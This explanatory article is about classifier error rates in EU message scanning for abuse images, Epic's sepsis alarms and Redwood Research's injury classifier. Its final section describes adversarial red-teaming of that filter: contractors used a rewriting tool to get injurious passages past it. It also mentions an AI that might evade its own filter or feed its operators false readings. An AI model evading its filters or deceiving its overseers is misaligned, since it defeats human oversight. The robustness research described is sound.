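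Each test also loses some of the real offenders. In one reader's example, analysts cut Rudmin's 30,000 false alarms in two rounds of review, leaving 300 or 400 people, 50 of them terrorists. The police could reasonably investigate a list like that, but it would omit 95% of the terrorists, because the first search missed 600 of the 1,000 and the reviews dropped another 350. The reader admitted to making up the numbers.

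### Scanning private messages

Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo (a social app popular with teenagers) already scan the messages of very large numbers of users in the European Union for child sexual abuse material. This scanning uses two methods with very different error rates, though supporters and opponents often discuss it as one technology.

Hash matching looks for images that people have already confirmed as abuse. A program reduces each image to a short code, called a hash, and checks whether the code is on a list, so it doesn't have to judge what the image shows. One kind of hash, MD5, finds only exact copies. PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, can also recognise resized or slightly altered copies. The list serves as Schneier's well-defined profile, but hash matching, like antivirus signatures, misses anything new.

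To find new images, a service needs a classifier trained on examples to recognize abuse, which may have to distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Other classifiers scan conversations for signs of grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* separates what a service looks for from whom it scans. Scanning everyone instead of a targeted group produces so many false positives because it lowers the base rate.

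According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as child sexual abuse material, a base rate of fewer than three in a million. If new abuse images were equally common, a classifier that caught all of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 9.6 million harmless items along with the 26,000 real ones. Only about 0.27% of the flagged items would be abuse images. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, that share would be 21%.

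Hash matching can do far better. Even if 1% of Microsoft's identifications were wrong, that would be 260 errors in 9.6 billion items, or about one in 37 million.

### What the published error rates measure

The Commission's report gives these error rates:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Share of hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
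| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Share of items acted on that Meta later restored |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Share of cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |

LinkedIn reported no errors, but it had found only three images in two years. Microsoft said it did not have enough data to calculate a rate.

These figures are all shares of flagged items, so they measure precision and don't directly measure the false-positive rate. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 matches in 2024, which makes the precision of its hash matching about 99.5%. The European Commission had already warned in its previous report, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), that the companies' methods do not necessarily match the statistical meaning of a false positive.

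Meta's rate probably understates its errors, because Meta counts a flag as correct unless it reverses the flag, usually after the user appeals. A mistaken flag can therefore count as correct because the user is too embarrassed to appeal or doesn't know how.

Yubo's precision may be respectable for such a difficult task, but it would be lower on a service where offenders were rarer. In 2024 Yubo's moderators acted on about 87 flagged cases for every 13 they dismissed. If the same classifier, with the same detection and false-positive rates, ran on a service where grooming was a hundred times rarer, it would flag about 0.87 real cases for every 13 false alarms, and its precision would fall from 87% to about 6%.

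Police figures look much worse than the companies'. In *'Danger to Democracy'*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning, cites an error rate of 48% for 2024 from Germany's federal police. In *Chat control evaluation report*, he puts the true rate at 50–75%, which he attributes to the German police and a former EU commissioner. The police and the companies are probably measuring different things. Software can match an image correctly and the resulting report can still fail to describe a crime under German law. Such a report takes up the time of a police force with limited staff, just as a software error would.

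As Breyer points out, the Commission could not establish a clear link between reports from the companies' scanning and convictions. It concluded that the data were too poor to determine whether the scanning was proportionate, but that nothing indicated that it was disproportionate.

### What happened to people who were flagged

Companies can remove the flagged material, suspend the account and report the user. In 2023, users appealed Meta's action on about 254,500 items, and Meta restored about 11,600 of them. In 2024, it restored about 1,800 after 76,900 appeals. Google restored 10 accounts after 297 appeals in 2023 and 19 after 216 appeals in 2024. Yubo restored about 50 after 1,159 complaints in 2023 and none after 31 complaints in 2024. None of the companies reported a user taking a complaint to court.

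Human review at Google does not seem to catch every mistake. Google's reviewers rejected only ten matches in 2024, yet the company restored nearly twice as many accounts on appeal. It may have restored some of them for reasons other than a reviewer's mistake, but the Commission's report does not give the reasons.

A wrongful report to the police can do more damage than a lost account. In *Chat control 2 CSAR a risk list*, the privacy blogger vrypan (2026) warns of house searches and entries in police databases. The same post cites a European Parliament study that found classifiers especially unreliable on images that teenagers share consensually with each other.

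News reports differ on which cases EU law requires a person to check. bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* states that companies may forward a case to the authorities only after a person has verified it. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* describes a narrower rule, under which a person must confirm new images and suspected grooming, but not necessarily every match with a known image.

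The reviewer acts as a second test, so human review works best if people and software make different mistakes. A reviewer will easily notice that a classifier has wrongly flagged a picture of a sand dune. But if the software can't tell whether someone is 17 or 19, a person looking at the same picture may not be able to tell either.

### The dispute over EU law

EU privacy law normally protects private messages from this kind of scanning. A temporary exception from 2021 let companies scan voluntarily, but it expired on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament declined to extend it. Law enforcement and child-protection groups objected strongly. Europol, the EU's police agency, handled 1.1 million files of tips in 2025 from the American clearing house for reports of online child sexual abuse, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual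 abuse*. More than 245 organisations condemned the lapse in ECLAG's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA*.

The exception came back in July. More members of Parliament voted to reject it than to accept it, but Kosmo reports that rejection needed an absolute majority of 360 votes and got only 314. The new rules run until 3 April 2028 and let companies look for known images, new images and grooming. They do not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

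The EU has been negotiating a permanent law, which critics call Chat Control, since 2022. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament wants searches to target individual users, require a judge's approval and cover only known material. At least nine member states want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

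In late November, Ireland, which was chairing the member states' talks, proposed making the voluntary exception permanent and adding compulsory searches aimed at particular users or parts of a service (heise online, *Chat scanning*). Critics replied that Parliament had asked for targeted searches to replace general scanning, so offering both was no compromise. On 2 December 2026 the two sides still disagreed and were due to meet again on 8 December.

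Supporters of scanning argue that it finds victims and offenders whom the police would otherwise miss. ECLAG and DOT Europe (2026), which represent child-protection groups and internet companies, call the existing tools well established and protective of privacy. But more than 600 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter, reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, warning that none of the tools for detecting known images, new images or grooming is reliable enough, and that they could expose the private data of millions of innocent people.

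The published figures support the scientists much more on new images and grooming than on known images. Hash matching appears accurate enough to run on billions of messages with few false alarms, at least while nobody is attacking it. An earlier scientists' letter warned that someone could make an innocent picture with the same hash as an illegal one, then use it to frame people or swamp the police. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* replied that people can also frame the innocent by other means and flood fire departments with false reports.

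The German bar association also objects to searching anyone's messages without concrete suspicion, an objection that would apply even if the software never made a mistake. Parliament's proposal addresses both this objection and the problem of false alarms. Targeting suspects protects everyone else's privacy and raises the share of offenders among the people searched, while limiting the search to known images keeps the more accurate detection method.

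A search under that limit misses new images and grooming conversations, which may lead investigators to a child who is still in danger. Someone has already found the known images, often years earlier. Misses therefore do the most harm in detecting new images and grooming, where classifiers are least reliable.

Offenders can also avoid both methods by moving to an encrypted service, without altering any pictures. The number of images, videos and other files in reports about the EU fell from 5.24 million in 2022 to 2.65 million in 2024. According to Breyer, the Commission attributes much of the drop in reports in 2024 to messaging services that adopted encryption. Software on the user's phone could check pictures before they are encrypted, but the 600 scientists warn that this would undermine the protection encryption gives everyone else. The temporary rules exclude such checks. The German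 bar association fears that the permanent law may allow them, because a draft leaked on 1 December dropped the explicit protection for encrypted messages.

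## Hospital alarms for sepsis

Many hospitals use classifiers to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Unlike offenders whose messages are scanned, patients have no reason to hide from these classifiers. Even so, one of the most widely used did much worse in an independent test than its developer had reported.

One in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids make survival more likely. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But early signs such as fever and a fast pulse also occur in many other illnesses, so doctors are often unsure whether a patient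 has sepsis until it is well advanced.

### From the patient record to an alarm

Older alarms used fixed rules. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes one hospital's pop-up, which appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation throughout the body and one for organ failure. A learned early-warning score instead weighs many facts from the electronic record.

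Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version used logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A later version uses the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures.

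The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. When the score reaches the hospital's threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert and examines the patient. A doctor may then order blood tests, antibiotics and a culture, which is a sample grown in a laboratory to look for bacteria. The alarm helps only if staff learn something new from it, early enough to matter, and act on it.

### The test at Michigan

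*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's model on the records of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a relevant diagnosis code along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours of one another. The alarm threshold was a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range.

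| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With an alarm | 6,971 |
| With sepsis and an alarm | 843 |
| With sepsis, an alarm and no timely antibiotics | 183 |

The model set off alarms for 18% of all stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught 18% of the cases. The model's precision was 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

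The usual measure of such a score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

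Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said their threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and it recommended a higher one for ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have caught fewer than the 33% of cases it caught at the researchers' threshold. The AUC would have stayed the same, because it measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds.

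Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also argued the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had used the same number to show how little the model added, because in most of the 843 cases it caught, the patient received antibiotics in time anyway. The 183 late treatments amount to one for every 38 stays with an alarm. Examining 38 patients to speed up one treatment could still be worthwhile if each examination took a few minutes, but only if staff kept examining patients after alarms.

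### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from what each side measured. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients.

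The Michigan team also excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3 p.m. In a test that includes every score before 3 p.m., the jump would count as almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis before the score rose. The first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor, so the doctor's order could itself raise the score.

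A later Michigan study tested how much the model depended on such clues. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) gives the results as 87% with all the data, 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes the last figure as no better than a coin toss. The model could still have helped a doctor who hadn't noticed that a colleague suspected sepsis, but it gave almost no warning before anyone suspected it.

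### Different hospitals and changing patients

Even with the same definition, a model can do well in one hospital and badly in another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the first Epic model that range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model caught only 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a precision of 7.6%. About half of its alerts came after sepsis had begun.

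The letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) sorts the causes of distribution shift in medicine into three groups: changes in technology, such as new laboratory tests and diagnosis codes; changes in population and setting, such as a new disease or a merger that brings in rural patients; and changes in behaviour, such as doctors ordering tests at different times. Financial incentives can also affect the labels. Higher payments for sepsis led to a measurable rise in recorded diagnoses, although nobody was trying to fool a classifier.

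The COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients hospitals saw and how strongly their symptoms indicated sepsis. Suppose that 80% of patients with sepsis have a fever and 10% of patients without it do. A fever then multiplies the odds of sepsis by eight. If half of the patients without sepsis now have COVID-19, and 80% of those have a fever, then 45% of all patients without sepsis have a fever, and a fever multiplies the odds by only about 1.8. Elkan's correction for a changed base rate would not fix this, because fever is now more common among patients without sepsis than it was in the training data.

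The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alarm in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had complained of too many alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, attributed the excess alerts to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found a similar surge elsewhere. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the daily number of alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But if the hospitals had only lost patients who never set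 off alerts, the share would have risen to about 14%. The study shows that the alarm became more disruptive, but it did not measure how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

Slower changes do less damage. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and used on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

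### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that addressed several of these problems. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. It also identifies sepsis using a clinical definition called Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens by a set amount around the time doctors suspect an infection.

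Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 visits at four health systems. They set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold (0–100) | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
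| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at all four, where the old version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision from 7% to 14%. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first sign. This is good evidence that Epic fixed much of the old version's dependence on clinicians' suspicions.

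A hospital can't simply copy another's alarm threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model also did better where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department. Infections that develop later in a hospital stay tend to be harder to predict.

Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. The study therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases there.

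*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* also tested the new version and found an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each correct one. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

### When an alarm changes its own label

A sepsis alarm can lead to treatment early enough that the patient never develops organ failure, and the hospital's records will then show a successful warning as a false alarm. Spam filters don't have this problem, because catching a message doesn't change whether it is spam.

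Researchers who use the Sepsis-3 definition usually treat orders for a culture and antibiotics as evidence that doctors suspected an infection. If an alarm prompts those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient can meet the definition without having sepsis.

Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without treatment. An alarm flags 60 of them and 240 other patients. The first row below shows the alarm's true performance. In the second row, early treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of the 60 patients. In the third, doctors treat 30 of the 240 other patients for infection, and those 30 get the sepsis label by mistake.

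| | Recorded sepsis cases | Flagged cases among them | Apparent detection rate | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm has no effect on labels | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20% |
| Treatment prevents 20 cases | 80 | 40 | 50% | 13% |
| Orders create 30 false cases | 130 | 90 | 69% | 30% |

These records understate the alarm's performance when it saves patients and overstate it when it misleads doctors. Retraining on them would make the problem worse, because the classifier would learn that the 20 patients it helped had harmless symptoms. Banks have a similar problem with the payments they refuse.

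Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledged that alarms might have inflated their results. They thought the effect was probably limited, because the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at each site and staff had already been getting alarms from the old version. Running both versions silently would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals relied on the alarms for patient care.

Their labels also omit every case of sepsis that doctors never treated, because those patients had no antibiotic orders. An alarm could help these patients most, but the study can't show whether the model would have found them.

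### Alarms that staff stop answering

The cost rule for thresholds treats the harm of each false alarm as fixed. In a hospital, each extra false alarm can also make staff less likely to respond to the next real one, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Suppose a lower threshold raises the share of sepsis cases that set off an alarm from 50% to 60%, but the extra alarms reduce the share of these alarms that staff answer from 80% to 60%. Staff would then respond to fewer sepsis cases, 36% instead of 40%.

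Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. He attributes this to fatigue and workload as well as the model's errors. If staff at Michigan had acknowledged 13% of the alerts in the 2021 study, regardless of which were correct, they would have responded to about 4% of the sepsis cases.

One hospital's rule-based sepsis alarm produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it, according to *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*. For its replacement, the team chose a threshold that kept false alarms low, even though the new alarm caught 76% of cases instead of the 80% they had aimed for.

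Hospitals can also silence repeat alarms for the same patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that an eight-hour pause after each alert greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low. Without silencing, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

### Do the alarms save lives?

The most prominent evidence in favour of sepsis alarms comes from the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Suchi Saria's team developed at Bayesian Health, a company she founded. Scientific American reported that about 2,000 health workers used it at five hospitals affiliated with Johns Hopkins.

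Roy Adams and colleagues published a study of patient outcomes in 2022. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, and that the researchers analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alarms a clinician confirmed promptly were less likely to die than those whose alarms went unconfirmed for longer.

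The study followed patients during ordinary care, so its results apply to real hospitals more directly than those of a test on old records would. But nobody assigned patients at random to a quick or slow response, and clinicians may respond faster to patients who are easier to treat. Suppose that 600 patients have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and 400 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk, whatever the response. If clinicians promptly confirm the alarms of 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, mortality will be 12.5% after a prompt response and 16.7% after a slow one, even though the speed of the response has no effect on survival.

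Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, which reduces this problem but can't account for differences missing from the records. A slow response may also be a sign of an overstretched ward, where other care suffers too. Every patient in the analysis had an alarm, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of responding to TREWS than about the value of installing it.

Aaron Boussina and colleagues compared patient outcomes before and after the installation of another system. The in-hospital death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after an emergency department introduced alerts for nurses, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. Other changes in care over the same period could have contributed.

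Randomised trials avoid these problems, but few exist and their results are mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes one by Shimabukuro and colleagues that found shorter hospital stays and lower mortality, and another by Scott and colleagues that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alarm raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

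A trial with 598 emergency patients found a larger effect. Patients in the alarm group waited a median of 2.3 hours for antibiotics, compared with 3.0 in the control group, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The system also automatically notified a pharmacist, so faster delivery of the drugs may explain as much of the improvement as the accuracy of the warning.

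## An experiment in near-perfect reliability

The researchers who tested Epic's second sepsis model set it to catch 60% of cases. In August 2021, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI alignment laboratory, began work on a classifier meant to miss almost nothing, even when people were trying to fool it. By late 2022 the team had concluded that it had fallen well short of that goal. The models it used are tiny by today's standards, but the project directly tested whether a text classifier can meet the demands of a high-stakes task, and the researchers published an account of what went wrong.

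### Stories without injuries

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that continues stories. A language model that Redwood had trained on fan fiction reads three sentences and writes a fourth. A classifier then rejects the new sentence if it introduces an injury to a person or animal, or makes an existing injury worse. Injuries include illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

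Injuries were an arbitrary stand-in for a catastrophe that a future AI system must never cause. In the situation the researchers had in mind, people can recognise a catastrophic output when they see one, but checking every output would be too slow or expensive once the system is in use. A classifier therefore has to learn from the outputs that people did check and then do the checking in their place.

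Because the task was simple, small models could do it well and a large team of non-experts could label the examples. This let the researchers aim for higher reliability than machine learning studies usually attempt. In an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler said the team had hoped for "many nines" (99.9% is three nines). He also wanted a task in which no program could decide for certain whether an output was a failure, because he expected real catastrophes to be just as hard to define in code.

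### When a false alarm costs almost nothing

Redwood trained the classifier, a version of the 304-million-parameter language model DeBERTa, on 166,210 passages that contractors had labelled. Injuries are uncommon even in adventure stories, so the team used hand-written rules to find more passages that contained them. One rule matched passages that had the word "sliced" near a weapon such as a sword and didn't mention food such as bread. These rules raised the share of injurious passages in the training data to about 10%.

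The team then looked for the lowest threshold that would not make the stories worse. Contractors compared pairs of continuations and chose the better one, so filtered text would win half of its comparisons with unfiltered text if filtering did not reduce quality. Redwood chose the lowest threshold at which it could be confident that filtered text would win at least 48%. For the classifiers it tested, this threshold was around 0.002 (0.2%), and a sentence had to score below it to pass the filter. In a final check on 5,000 story openings, the filtered text won between 49.2% and 49.6% of the comparisons.

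At this threshold the classifier flagged about a quarter of all harmless sentences. A story generator can tolerate this because it can write another sentence, whereas a bank that refused a quarter of honest payments would lose customers. While the system was running, the classifier rejected 50–60% of the sentences it saw, so the generator needed an average of 2 to 2.5 attempts per accepted sentence. It failed to produce an acceptable sentence within 100 attempts for at most 13 of the 5,000 openings.

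Ziegler acknowledged to Filan that such caution reduces quality unusually little in storytelling, because many continuations are about equally good. A program that plays Go often has only a few good moves, so a filter that rejected a quarter of them at random would make it play worse.

Repeated attempts also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it accepts one in 1,000 injurious sentences and 70% of harmless ones. If 2.4% of the generator's sentences after a certain opening are injurious, about one in 28,000 accepted sentences will be injurious. In the middle of a sword fight, where 95% of the generator's sentences might be injurious, the figure is one in 38. The classifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the generator writes few harmless sentences for it to accept during the sword fight.

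Counting the errors among accepted test sentences would therefore understate the failure rate, because openings like the sword fight contribute few accepted sentences. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each accepted sentence a weight:

weight = 1 / (share of continuations of that opening that the classifier accepts).

An accepted sentence has a weight of 20 if the classifier accepts only 5% of the continuations of its opening. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the accepted sentences that are injurious divided by the total weight of all accepted sentences.

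### Training on the classifier's mistakes

Redwood then tried to improve the classifier with adversarial training, the cycle of attack and retraining used in malware research. Malware researchers could generate disguised programs automatically, but no model could reliably tell whether a rewritten sentence still described an injury. If one had existed, Redwood would have used it as the classifier. People therefore had to check every example.

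In the first round, contractors wrote their own passages on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage once its score fell below 5%, if they believed it still described an injury. This produced 1,492 passages. Other contractors labelled just under half of them injurious, but all of them went into the training data.

Next, GPT-3, a large language model, paraphrased these passages. Redwood discarded the paraphrases that the classifier rejected, because training on them would have taught the classifier nothing new, and had people label the rest. This added 12,514 passages at little cost, and 21% of them were injurious.

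For the last round, the team built a tool to help contractors edit injurious passages from the generator until the classifier's score fell far enough. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible substitutes, starting with those that lowered the score most. In one passage that the classifier missed, a swordsman looks down as the cloth of his trouser leg darkens "from inside" and congratulates his opponent. This round added 4,904 passages. Redwood retrained the classifier partway through, and the average time to produce a successful example rose from 13 minutes to 22.

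In an informal trial, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in three and a half hours without it. A later comparison by Redwood is better evidence than one person's experience on one task, and it found a speed-up of about two times.

The contractors could write anything, as long as a reader would still find an injury in it. This gave them far more freedom than attackers have in many studies of image classifiers, where they may change each picture only slightly. Redwood even allowed passages that its generator would almost never produce. It reasoned that a powerful AI system might one day try to get text past its own filter, so a weakness was worth fixing even if no current model would exploit it.

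### What improved

Redwood trained four classifiers on the same number of passages, replacing some of the ordinary ones with the results of each additional kind of attack. It tested them on 100,033 new passages that it had not selected for violence, of which 2,447 were injurious:

| Training data | Injurious passages missed (of 2,447) | Harmless passages flagged | Estimated injuries per 100,000 filtered sentences |
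|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages only | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| With contractors' own examples | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 |
| With tool-assisted examples as well | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 |

Without a filter, about 2,400 sentences in 100,000 introduced an injury. The first classifier, with ordinary training and a very low threshold, cut this by a factor of about 800, to about 3 in 100,000. Adversarial training made no measurable difference to this rate. The last classifier's estimate is lower than the first's, but their 95% ranges overlap heavily (0 to 7.0 for the first and 0 to 5.6 for the last), and Ziegler and colleagues thought even these ranges were too narrow.

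The few misses were mostly debatable. In one, a character tells another that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean that he was hurt, ill or drunk. When failures are this rare, disagreements about the definition matter as much as the classifier's mistakes. The labellers disagreed on 391 test passages, and a third person had to decide.

Adversarial training did help against the attack it was designed for. Using the tool, contractors took about 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and about twice as long to find one in the last. The last classifier also caught many of the examples they had written to fool earlier versions. Examples that fooled the last classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that retraining removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

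Still, spending half an hour finding each failure might deter a spammer, who earns a fraction of a cent per message, but it is not much of an obstacle to someone planning a catastrophe.

### Redwood's correction

Redwood Research first presented these results in an upbeat blog post. Later in 2022, its *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called that post's tone "too positive" and expressed regret for giving a misleading impression. The team had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. But the system still failed on some randomly chosen text, and some of the failures people could find by searching for them were blatant.

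In the worst published example, a man shouts a string of words about patrol vehicles and night-time spying before his eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass. A team member found it in about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool.

One reader replied that GPT-3 detected the death when prompted to check the passage a sentence at a time. A member of the project answered that this was unsurprising, because the passage had been built to fool a different model. To compare the two models fairly, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tools and measure how long they took to find a failure.

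The classifier had also learned little from its adversarial training data. With the threshold raised to 0.5, it classified more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted passages as harmless, although most were injurious. Redwood Research attributed this to the model being too small to learn much from about 6,000 such examples. It also suspected that some of the improvement in the attack tests was superficial. The classifier may have learned to flag text that looked as if a contractor had edited it with the tool, which would not help against an attacker with a different style.

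The team drew several lessons, which it called informed speculation. Contractors had been told to push the score as low as possible, and the easiest way was to make the injury vague. Paying them for the most blatant failures would have given the classifier better examples of what it most needed to catch. Redwood had also retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so they could repeat a trick that worked. More frequent retraining would have forced them to find new tricks.

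Ziegler told Filan that he also regretted defining injury so broadly. He would have preferred to judge the classifier only on clear injuries, but train it to reject doubtful cases as well, as a safety margin. The actual experiment judged the classifier on the doubtful cases too, so a reasonable difference of opinion could count as a catastrophe.

His other regret was that the classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence. The catastrophes that worry alignment researchers, such as a system breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false readings, require skill. A larger model would have made fewer mistakes about injuries, but that would have been little evidence of whether training can stop a capable system from doing harm deliberately.

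Redwood Research did not think the project proved that adversarial training fails, since its own choices could explain the weak results. That seems right, because the experiment shows that one or two rounds of attacks on a small model are not enough, but not what many rounds on a large model would achieve. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks in which a program could recognise a failure, and by 2023 outside critics believed it had largely dropped this line of research. AI companies still use the procedure for the filters they put on their language models, with people and programs searching for failures before and after release.

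### How many tests are enough?

Even a classifier that passed every test might not have met Redwood's goal, because very low failure rates are hard to measure. Suppose a system fails on a share p of its inputs and a tester tries n of them, chosen independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

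(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. Medical researchers use it to estimate the maximum risk of side effects that never appeared in a trial. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the risk of a stroke could still be as high as one in 500.

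To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure, 30 times as many as Redwood ran. If two people label each passage, as in Redwood's test, and each label takes ten seconds, the labeling would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years for one full-time employee. A single failure raises the number needed to about 4.7 million.

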